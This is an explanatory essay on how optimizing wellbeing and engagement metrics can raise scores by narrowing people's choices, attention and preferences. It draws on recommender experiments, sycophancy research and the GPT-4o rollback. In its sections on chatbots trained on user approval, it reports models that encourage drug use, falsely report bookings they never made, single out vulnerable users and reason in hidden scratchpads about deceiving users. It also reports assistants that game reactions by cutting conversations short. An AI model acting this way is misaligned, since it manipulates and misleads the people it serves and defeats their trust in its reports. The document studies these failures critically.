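# Raising Wellbeing Scores by Simplifying the Person

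## What a wellbeing score measures and the ways to raise it

A wellbeing metric is a number that represents how well someone is doing, such as a satisfaction rating, a score on a loneliness scale, a nurse's count of agitated episodes, or the minutes a person spends in an app. Governments, hospitals and software companies rely on these numbers because nobody can observe wellbeing directly, and some automated systems are now used to raise them. A system can raise a score by improving the person's situation. It can also leave the situation unchanged and raise the score by simplifying the person, so that they choose from fewer options, notice less, think fewer things through or hope for less.

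Suppose a woman wants ten things. She has four of them: a dry flat, a steady job, a weekly dinner with her sister and a knee that no longer hurts. She lacks a garden, day shifts instead of nights, an end to her debts, a partner, conversational Portuguese and a week by the sea each summer. If her score is the share of her wants that she has satisfied, it is 40%. An assistant that helps her move to day shifts and clear her debts raises it to 60%. If a coaching app instead talks her out of wanting the garden, the day shifts, the partner, the Portuguese and the sea, she has four of the five things she still wants. Her score is then 80%, twenty points higher than with the assistant's help, although she still works nights and owes the same money.

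Per want, the coaching app raises her score less than satisfying wants does. Satisfying one more want would lift her from 40% to 50%, while dropping one unmet want lifts her only to 4 out of 9, about 44%. In general, if someone has *m* of *w* wants, satisfying *k* more gives (*m* + *k*)/*w* and dropping *k* unmet ones gives *m*/(*w* − *k*). Satisfying gives the higher score until *k* covers every unmet want, when both reach 100%. But dropping wants is easier, because day shifts require a willing employer, while a change of heart may require only some conversation. Four dropped wants (4 out of 6, or 67%) beat two satisfied ones, so the app comes out ahead whenever talking her out of a want takes less than half as much effort as supplying it. Personal growth can also lower the score. If she takes up the cello and starts wanting to play in a quartet, hers falls to 4 out of 11, about 36%.

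In 1890, the American psychologist William James described much the same fraction in a chapter reproduced by the Classics in the History of Psychology archive. He defined self-esteem as success divided by "pretensions", meaning what a person has staked themselves on being or doing, and observed that reducing pretensions raises self-esteem just as increasing success does. No real survey counts wants in this way, but a woman who rates her life 8 out of 10 has compared it with something, even though her score doesn't show the comparison.

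### Three ways a score can rise

A person's wellbeing score can rise in three ways. Her circumstances can improve, for example when she gets out of debt. She can change, for example by no longer wanting a garden. Or the record of her life and wants can change while both stay the same.

A wellbeing score can change because the survey changed, which is easy to overlook. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, reports that people on average give higher wellbeing answers over the phone than face to face, and lower ones on the web. An agency that switched from face-to-face to phone interviews could therefore report a higher score even if nobody's wellbeing had improved. Question order also affects answers, so the guide advises against asking about life satisfaction straight after income or discrimination.

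An average wellbeing score can also rise because unhappy people leave the study. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial with 467 participants, of whom 313 answered all three surveys. Those 313 had begun the month in better mental health than the people who left. Comparing the average for everyone at the start with the average for those who remained at the end would therefore have shown a rise even if no one felt better. Castelo and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by comparing the same people over time.

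The distinction between a change in the person and a change in how they report their wellbeing is not always clear. Someone who answers 6 before a hospital stay and 8 after it may feel better, or may have changed their idea of what a 6 means.

### Four things to narrow

Options are what a person has to choose from. A parent who lays out two shirts instead of opening the wardrobe gets a calmer child and a quicker morning. Attention is what a person notices. Someone who turns off news alerts worries less, though the news is the same. Deliberation is the thinking that comes before a choice, and a driver who follows the navigation app's route without weighing the alternatives does less of it. Expectations are what a person hopes for or thinks they are owed. James gives the example of Bostonians who would be happier if they stopped keeping up a "Musical Self" and let people hear them call a symphony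 a nuisance.

Simplifying a person can raise their wellbeing score in several ways. With fewer options, they have fewer rejected alternatives to regret. With less attention, they think of fewer things they lack. Less deliberation means less doubt and effort, and lower expectations mean they judge their life by a lower standard.

Few people would object to these examples. Narrowing is not bad by definition, and each case needs its own judgment. The trial by Castelo and colleagues is a good example of welcome narrowing. Participants agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on their laptops. One group began at once, while the other waited two weeks and served as the comparison. Across both groups, the average gain divided by the spread of individual changes was 0.45 on an index of mood and life satisfaction,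 0.56 on an index of mental health and 0.23 on a computerized test of sustained attention. The attention result carries particular weight because people cannot improve on that test just by describing themselves more kindly. Without the internet on their phones, participants socialized more in person, exercised more and spent more time in nature, and the researchers traced part of the benefit to these changes.

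The trial has limits. Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, and everyone knew whether their phone was blocked. All of them had also agreed to try it. In the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, recommended that employers who offer such apps let workers decide whether to use them.

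James wrote that giving up a pretension can be as great a relief as fulfilling it. He described a man who lost every penny in the Civil War and rolled in the dust, saying he had not felt so free since he was born. But James thought the Stoic habit of disowning whatever one cannot control came naturally only to narrow and unsympathetic characters. Someone who renounces a good because it is out of reach is soon tempted to deny that it was ever a good, and may come to deny the worth of people in the same way.

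### What each kind of metric leaves out

The most immediate measures are ratings of how people feel at the moment. Castelo and colleagues texted participants four times a week to ask how they felt right then, from 1 (bad) to 10 (good). In the first two weeks, the people with blocked phones averaged 6.62 and the people still waiting averaged 6.02. Official surveys similarly ask how happy, worried, calm or sad a person felt yesterday. These answers are little affected by faulty memory, but they leave out anything beyond the moment. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for chat assistants that serve long-term wellbeing, gives the examples of a woman in labor and an athlete in the gym, who are both in pain but glad of what they are doing. It also describes the reverse, a person who enjoys an evening of snacks and social media while knowing that it does them no good.

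The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) measures life satisfaction by asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. Its notes for interviewers explain that the answer should be a considered judgment, not a reading of current mood. The score doesn't show what standard people used to judge their lives, and people with few opportunities may have lowered theirs to match. The OECD's companion questions could reveal some of this. One asks how worthwhile people find the things they do, and another asks how hopeful they are about the future, where hope includes a sense of being able to bring about good outcomes. After her sessions with the coaching app, the woman with ten wants might well report more satisfaction and less hope, and a survey that asked only about satisfaction would miss the drop in hope.

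Symptom scales count troubles, such as low mood or anxiety, usually over the past two or four weeks. That window suits their purpose of finding people whose distress persists. The scales ignore everything good in a life, which is fine for screening but becomes a problem when someone adopts them as a goal, since a person with no symptoms and nothing to look forward to gets a perfect score.

When people have trouble answering for themselves, as in advanced dementia, staff often record visible behavior such as shouting, pacing and refusing food. The OECD rules out answers given on another person's behalf in its own surveys, but a care home may have no alternative to staff observations. Contentment and resignation can look the same in these records.

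Engagement, finally, is observed use of a product, such as clicks, minutes, messages or return visits. It costs almost nothing to collect and nobody has to answer a question, but it is the weakest of the five measures of wellbeing. In the phone trial, average daily screen time in the group that started first fell from 314 minutes to 161, while mood, mental health and attention all improved. A company that used screen time to measure its customers' wellbeing would have recorded a large decline. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, gives the general reason in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). People choose things that harm them because they don't know the consequences, are addicted or heavily discount the future.

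People use the 0-to-10 scale differently, but an OECD review (2025) of more than a decade of research concludes that the survey data are still meaningful. Dissatisfaction with a job or a marriage also predicts quitting and divorce. This evidence concerns answers that people simply gave, so it is weaker support for a score that a system has been working to raise. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a call for AI that promotes human flourishing, holds that flourishing is too varied to fit into a single reward signal, but it also asks researchers to turn flourishing into metrics that machines can use.

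### How a system learns to raise a number

Optimizing a metric means searching for whatever raises it. Reinforcement learning is a common way to build systems that do this. The system receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and it chooses its next action from what it has seen so far using a rule called the policy. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The reward doesn't indicate why it is high. Gabriel describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It circled endlessly, scoring well, and never finished the race.

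Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, learn mostly from behavior. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its feed in January 2026. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, a model uses a user's history, such as likes, replies, viewing time and blocks, to predict how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in various ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. An inflammatory post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. A pleasant post with a 15% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and no chance of a block scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so it appears lower in the feed. The trade publication PPC Land lists the fifteen reactions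 that the real system predicts. They include "not interested", muting and reporting, so the system accounts for some displeasure, but they don't include whether the user is glad a week later to have spent the evening on X.

Chat assistants learn more from ratings. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's account, in which developers then train the model on examples of ideal answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. To turn those choices into numbers, developers commonly assume that people usually choose the better answer, and do so more reliably when the difference is bigger. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β*U*). *U* is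 the option's value to the chooser, and β sets how consistent the chooser is, from random at zero to flawless at infinity. If β = 1 and one of two answers is worth one point more, people pick it about 73% of the time. Developers use the formula in reverse, so if raters prefer one answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, it gets a value one point higher. A preference model then learns to predict these values for new answers, and its predictions serve as the reward.

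Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this treats preferences as fixed and complete, when people often form them on the spot from reasons and values. It also doesn't account for how an answer affects the person who receives it, including any change in what they later want.

OpenAI ran into a version of the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT‑4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update after three days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

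Better raters would not entirely fix this, because people like the flattering answer at the time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabeled, and favored the flattering one when choosing which to keep talking to. The paper also reports that flattering assistants made people less satisfied with their human contacts, although people spent as much time with others as before. Neither a rating at the end of a chat nor a count of hours spent with others would detect that drop in satisfaction.

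Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is kind and may be true. It would win most comparisons with a reply that asked the user to look harder at the situation, that night and the next. Over several weeks the user puts off an honest look at where things stand, and no single rating counts against the assistant. Asking the user a month later about regret or clarity might reveal the delay, but the response would be hard to trace to any particular reply, and it would be one answer against a month of nightly approval.

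## Why an optimizing system may change the person

An assistant that seeks approval for each reply separately can delay someone's honest assessment of a romance without planning to. A system that maximizes its total reward over many sessions can also raise that total by changing what the person wants, so that later sessions yield more reward. Researchers have worked out this argument most fully for recommender systems, where the mathematics is short.

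In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and an item as a list of the same length, *x*ₜ. The user's engagement with the item is *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the entries stand for cooking and politics, and a user has preferences (0.6, 0.6). A pure cooking video, (1, 0), gets an engagement of 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.6. A pure politics video gets the same.

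These preferences are part of a larger internal state, *z*ₜ, which also includes everything else that shapes the user's later behavior, such as what they expect to find in the feed. At each step the recommender shows a short list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The slate then changes the internal state to *z*ₜ₊₁. So each slate produces some engagement now and also changes the user who will see the next one.

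A recommender that pursues long-run engagement maximizes the sum of *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ over time. Suppose a run of angry political clips changes a user's preferences for cooking and politics from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.1, 1.0). Each politics video now adds 1.0 to the sum instead of 0.6. The sum has no term for the lost interest in cooking, and it would be just as high if the user had arrived with the narrow preferences. A change in *u* affects the reward only through later engagement, and some preferences produce more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for this: a platform may have more content for some tastes, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than lukewarm ones.

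### When steering pays

Suppose a user with broad tastes yields 6 units of engagement per session. If the system shows narrow material that the user doesn't yet much like for one session, that session yields only 3, but the user's tastes narrow to match and every later session yields 9.

For the same user and videos, whether steering yields more reward depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. Over one session, leaving the user alone yields 6 and steering yields 3. Over two sessions, both yield 12. Steering yields more over three sessions, by 21 to 18, and over five, by 39 to 30. Over *H* sessions, the total is 6*H* without steering and 3 + 9(*H* − 1) with it, so steering yields more whenever *H* is greater than 2.

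Many systems have no fixed last session, so their designers discount the future by multiplying a reward by a factor γ for each session of delay. Steering loses 3 units now and gains 3 in every later session, so it raises the total discounted reward when γ + γ² + γ³ + … is greater than 1, which happens when γ is above one half. For example, a system that maximizes this total would steer if it weighted the next session at 60% of the current one.

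Whether the user has gained depends on which tastes are used to measure the gain. If the narrow material rates 3 a session by the user's original tastes, five sessions are worth 15, compared with 30 for leaving the user alone. The system's own total is 39.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker case with the same break-even point. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who dislikes them. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and gains 100 for each later one. Its total is positive from the third exposure onward.

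They also prove a general result. Suppose a user can be in one of two states, and some available action moves them permanently from the first to the second. If the best average reward is even slightly higher in the second state, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch, because any loss of reward from switching happens once while the gain recurs. The theorem assumes that each action's effect is certain and that the user never drifts back, which is rarely true of real people.

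The person does not have to end up unhappy. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about health than by endlessly encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up truly satisfied, like the woman whose coaching app talked her out of the garden and the day shifts.

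### Why a short horizon is only a partial remedy

A myopic policy, which maximizes only the immediate reward, would take the 6 units without changing the user's tastes. If long horizons cause the problem, making every system myopic might solve it.

One reason is that some harmful influence raises the score immediately. For example, if a misleading headline scores 8 units tonight but makes the user trust the feed less, every later night might score only 4, while honest headlines would score 6 a night. A myopic system, which counts only tonight, picks the misleading headline. A system that counts five nights picks the honest ones, because they total 30 instead of 24. Carroll and colleagues discuss this kind of clickbait in the 2024 paper and note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every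 incentive to influence people. A longer horizon includes more of the delayed harm in the total, but it also makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to raise the score.

The other reason is that a system can shift people by accident. Someone who likes cooking and history equally might happen to click on three cooking videos in a row. The recommender infers a taste for cooking and shows more of it. The user grows fonder of what they see most and clicks on cooking again, which confirms the inference. The system only responds to the latest clicks, without ever comparing one future with another.

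*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes such a loop mathematically. The recommender is designed as if tastes were fixed, but users' tastes move toward whatever it recommends. Like most systems that learn from feedback, it balances exploring, which means trying items whose appeal is uncertain, with exploiting what already seems to work. Under some conditions it still learns what the population likes, but with more exploitation it can polarize users' preferences. In the cooking example, an occasional history video would give the taste for history a chance to survive.

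### What happened to the simulated users

In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated users, whose preferences a researcher can observe directly. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all the users started near 130°. Their tastes moved toward whatever was convenient, because each user compared the engagement they could expect from new tastes with what they could expect from their current ones. Someone in a town whose only cinema shows mostly westerns might come to like westerns in the same way.

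The researchers also made some tastes more profitable than others by having users choose more consistently near two points on the circle, 80° and 270°. They set β, the measure of consistency in the choice formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give, to 1 and 4 there. When β rises from 1 to 4, users pick an item worth one point more than its rival about 98% of the time instead of 73%, so a recommender can earn more from them.

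One recommender learned to maximize engagement over the whole interaction, and a second, myopic one maximized it at each step. The table shows the average total engagement for each, first as the system would count it and then according to two other sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Long-horizon | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user held at each moment | 7.49 | 5.71 |
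| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 1.99 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 |

The long-horizon recommender did 31% better by its own measure, but the choices it led users to make had slightly negative value by the tastes they started with. It had moved users far from those tastes and crowded them into one region of the circle. The myopic recommender moved them the same way but less far. Its shortfall was also large, even though it was not rewarded for planning ahead.

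A recommender that chose slates at random served as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Users' tastes still changed, but they stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way from tastes under the other two recommenders. Starting preferences are therefore a poor guide to what a person would have become. Carroll and colleagues also used the random drift as a "safe shift", a baseline for penalizing other changes during training.

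All of these users were computer programs, and the researchers say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the steering strategy when it exists and is rewarded, but not how often that is the case on a real platform.

### Are real recommenders making people predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a coauthor of both of these papers, had already argued confidently in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks do so by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". In his account, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms push users toward such views. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

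A recommender can guess right more often when a user is more predictable. Suppose a user wants one of four kinds of video each evening, all equally often, and the system cannot tell which. Its guess is right on 25% of evenings. If the user comes to want politics on 85% of evenings, the system can be right 85% of the time by always showing politics, even if the user enjoys each video no more than before.

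The claim goes well beyond the evidence as a description of what deployed systems were doing in 2019. An algorithm that maximizes the chance of the next click is not rewarded for making the user more predictable later, so it could do so only by accident. Long-horizon recommenders can be rewarded for it, and YouTube and Meta have both worked on such systems. But these systems learn from noisy clicks, in which the small, delayed gain from changing a taste has to be detectable alongside the much easier gain from serving the tastes people already have. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

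Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break the feedback loop into three links that researchers can test separately. What people engage with must affect what the system shows them, which must affect what they think, which must affect what they engage with next. There is some evidence for each link. Automated accounts that watch partisan videos tend to receive more of them. Facebook changed the emotions people expressed in their posts by altering their feeds. People tend to choose material that agrees with them, though usually only weakly. The effects are mostly small or depend on the setting, and the studies measure such different things that nobody can combine their results to show a complete loop. Stray and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the whole loop on a real platform.

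Data from shops and streaming services don't settle whether Russell's claim is true. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an analysis of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, in which users who followed recommendations formed increasingly tight clusters based on what they clicked. We would expect this if Russell were right, but people who follow recommendations may already differ from people who ignore them, and clicks don't directly measure what people want.

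Rising predictability would not prove steering either, because a platform may get better at predicting someone just by watching them for longer. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) cites research on electronic purchases which found that shoppers' visits to merchants are irregular over short periods but highly regular over long ones. For a convincing test, researchers would randomly assign users to a long-horizon or a myopic recommender and then, months later and away from the app, ask both groups what they want. Until someone runs such a test, Russell's claim is only a reasonable hypothesis about real recommenders.

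### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Stray and colleagues point out that small average effects could conceal large effects on a few people. An early experiment with language models, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), produced that pattern. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot toward highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot. They prepared 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

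In the first setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. In the second, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked political questions. Harmful behavior emerged in all four within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use, reported bookings it had not made, and endorsed extreme political opinions.

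The case of the undecided users is the closest match to the recommender that changes its audience. These users had not asked for encouragement, but if they took the harmful step, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, which raised their ratings of the chatbot's next messages. The chatbot learned to raise its score by leaving out the drawbacks, which narrowed what users deliberated about, and many more of them took the step. The researchers concede that this feedback was unrealistic, since few people who try a cigarette promptly reward whoever recommended it.

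Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population of simulated users. Only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the other 98% appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than the original model.

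The remedies were disappointing. Adding conventional safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training material. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which would keep them from complaining that no flight was available. It asked, for instance, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

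*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found similar targeting when the model could see users' traits, and then hid the traits. The model could no longer tell which users would reward validation, so training settled on an average across users. The model still distinguished people who were at fault in a dispute from people who were not, but it endorsed both more readily, even when users had explicitly asked not to be validated. Withholding personal information from a chatbot may therefore stop it from singling out vulnerable users, but only by exposing everyone to some of the same treatment.

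These users were also simulated, but Meta has tried something similar on real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a reply from Meta's assistant will receive a heart, or "Love" reaction. They used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to different versions of the assistant, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, a rise from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

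Part of the gain came from users' habit of leaving a heart when a conversation is ending, which has little to do with satisfaction. The assistant therefore learned to end conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one comparison, the original assistant asked an unhappy user what was on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart left out that question and said that tough times are temporary. The test measured only reactions, so it is evidence that optimization exploits users' habits but not that it changes their preferences. It is still a useful warning that rewards based on single replies can favor cutting short the conversation a person came for.

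Training on engagement no longer requires live users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a small language model on rewards from a second model that simulates how users would engage with the first model's output. Simulation avoids experimenting on real people, but any errors in how the simulated users respond to influence become errors in the reward.

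### Intent, incentive and side effect

People call many of these cases manipulation, a word that suggests intent, and some are intentional. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, designed rewards for polarizing or depolarizing the users of a simulated news feed, to show that an operator could do so deliberately. Sparr did not claim that any platform was doing this.

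A system can have an incentive to change people even if its designers don't intend it to. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person. The five-session recommender has this incentive even if its designers only wanted people to enjoy their evenings. But training may fail to find the best available policy, so a system may not act on the incentive. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

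Williams and colleagues let a trained version of the chatbot write out its reasoning in a scratchpad hidden from the user. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it often supported deceiving the user for their supposed good. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the chatbot intended to manipulate people, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. They suggest that training had biased the reasoning toward whatever conclusion the reward favored.

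A side effect is a change that the objective does not reward. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a personal assistant that keeps a record of its user's values and acts on it faithfully. At each step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values, and the assistant's influence moves the user a fraction α of the way back toward the record. Suppose the user moves from 0 to 1 on some value while the record is still at 0, with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.3. Leaving out friends and all other influences, the user is at 0.7 after one step and 0.52 after two, and eventually the user and the record meet at 0.25. The assistant has undone three quarters of the user's change, although its only aim was to match the user's values.

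Similar accidents can happen in the training data. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) considers a model whose better answers also happen to promote something, such as a brand. Raters choose those answers for their quality, but the comparisons don't record why, so training also reinforces the promotion.

Shortening the horizon would remove the five-session recommender's incentive to steer, but it wouldn't help the user with the outdated record, whose assistant already has no long-term reward. Detecting either kind of influence requires comparing people with what they would have become if the system had done nothing, which nobody can observe for any individual user.

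## What recommendations do to the range of choices

Spotify and Netflix have both tested their recommendations by giving different ones to large random groups of users and comparing the averages. Personalized recommendations narrowed people's podcast listening on Spotify but spread viewing over more titles on Netflix. Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in whose variety the researchers measured and what they compared personalized recommendations with.

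### The feedback loop

Suppose a podcast app has 24 slots on its home page, and a new user likes history, comedy, sport and science equally. By chance, six of her first twelve clicks are on history and two are on each of the others. The app estimates her interest in each genre from its share of her clicks and divides the slots to match, so history gets 12 and the others get 4 each. She clicks on half of what she sees in every genre, which adds six clicks for history and two for each of the others. History still has half of her clicks, so the estimate looks right, but her new clicks mostly reflect how the app divided the slots.

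Each new click also changes the estimate less as clicks accumulate. At the start, one extra click on comedy would have raised its share from 17% to 23%. After ten visits like this one, she has made 132 clicks, and one more on comedy raises its share only from 16.7% to 17.3%. If she loses interest in history at that point, the estimate will be slow to reflect it.

So far the early accident has persisted without growing, but it grows if the app favors its leading guess more heavily, for example by dividing the slots in proportion to the squares of the click counts. History then starts with 18 slots and the others with 2 each. After one visit her click totals are 15, 3, 3 and 3, and history gets 89% of the next page. Comedy, sport and science have few chances to be clicked, although her tastes have not changed.

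A recommender system can limit what a user sees, and the user's tastes may also change later. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls the limited selection a "filter bubble" and the change in the user's own interest after repeated exposure an "echo chamber". In the paper's simulation, every item has an interest score, and the chance of a click is 50% at a score of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. For an item that grows on the user, the score rises by a small step with each click and falls by the same step each time the user ignores it. An item at 1 therefore tends to climb, and one at −1 tends to sink.

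The simulated recommenders showed five items at a time. With every recommender that tried to pick appealing items, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. Random recommendations led in the same direction, but slowly. Greater accuracy made the narrowing worse, because a system that correctly predicts what the user likes best keeps showing it. Exploration could revive a neglected taste, but it could also speed up the narrowing by finding the items whose appeal to the user grows fastest. Jiang and colleagues recommend a constantly growing pool of items, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them. Their result depends on strong interests growing stronger with exposure, but people can also tire of a favorite song.

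### Measuring variety

Researchers often measure variety with Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a person's listening that goes to genre *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Someone who gives four genres 25% each gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 from each genre, or 2 bits in total. Someone who splits their listening 85/5/5/5 gets 0.20 from the big genre and about 0.22 from each small one, or roughly 0.85 bits. Raising 2 to the power *H* turns this back into a number of equally used genres, which is 4 for the first listener and 1.8 for the second. A person who only ever plays one genre has an entropy of zero.

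The measure depends on how the categories are drawn. If the app splits sport into football and tennis, a fan who follows both gets a higher score without changing their habits. Entropy also ignores how alike the items are. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who plays two Beatles songs equally often and gets the same score as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

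Entropy can describe one person or a whole audience, and the two can move in opposite directions. If four friends each watch a different film, each friend's entropy is zero and the group's is 2 bits. If all four then watch the same two films, each friend's entropy rises to 1 bit while the group's falls to 1. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (2024) and found the terms so inconsistent that they built their own classification, which separates individual from collective diversity.

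### The Spotify experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a shelf of ten suggestions labeled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. In the treatment group, a neural network chose the ten based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age bracket and country.

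The personalized shelf increased podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Among people who played at least one podcast, personalization lowered the average entropy of podcast categories by 11.51%, meaning that each person's listening was narrower on average. It raised diversity across users, a measure of how far listeners differ from the average listener, by 5.96%. Both results make sense when the alternative is a list of hits that everyone in the same demographic group shares.

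The 11.51% fall comes from comparing different kinds of people, because the personalized shelf also attracted listeners who would otherwise have played nothing. These newcomers could have lowered the average by themselves if they sampled only a single show. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimate a similar fall of 11.29% among people who would have listened with either shelf, though they had to infer who those people were from age, gender and the age of the account. But across all users, counting those who played nothing as zero, average entropy rose by 21.16%.

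The experiment also measured very little listening. The reported averages imply that listeners in the control group streamed about 1.6 podcasts each over the two weeks, so the entropy depends heavily on podcast makers' category tags. One stream of a show with four tags counts as a quarter of a stream in each category and gives an entropy of 2 bits, while one stream of a show with a single tag gives zero. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people playing shows with fewer tags. The experiment is good evidence that personalization changed what people tried first, but weaker evidence about the breadth of their interests.

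The rise in streams also does not show that anyone was better off. All of it came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, and those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer. Some newcomers presumably found a show they loved, while others may have tapped on something familiar and regretted the half hour, or given up music they would have enjoyed more, but nobody asked them. Holtz and colleagues state that they took the company's perspective and did not study whether users benefited. The phone-blocking trial by Castelo and colleagues showed that wellbeing can rise while use falls.

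### Broad listeners stay longer

A company might care about variety for its own sake. Anderson and colleagues studied the music listening of more than 100 million Spotify users. They placed every song in a mathematical space where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together, then calculated how tightly each person's songs clustered. They called people with tightly clustered songs specialists and people with scattered songs generalists.

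Generalists were much more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, specialists left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the average for all users, compared with 5 points above for generalists. Among very active subscribers, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 below. Generalists on the free version were also up to 35 points more likely to start paying. These comparisons are between people who played similar numbers of songs, so heavier use alone doesn't explain the differences.

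The study also found that the music people found for themselves, through searches or their own playlists, was almost always more varied than the music that algorithms and curated playlists supplied to the same people. Users whose listening became more varied over the year shifted from supplied music toward their own libraries.

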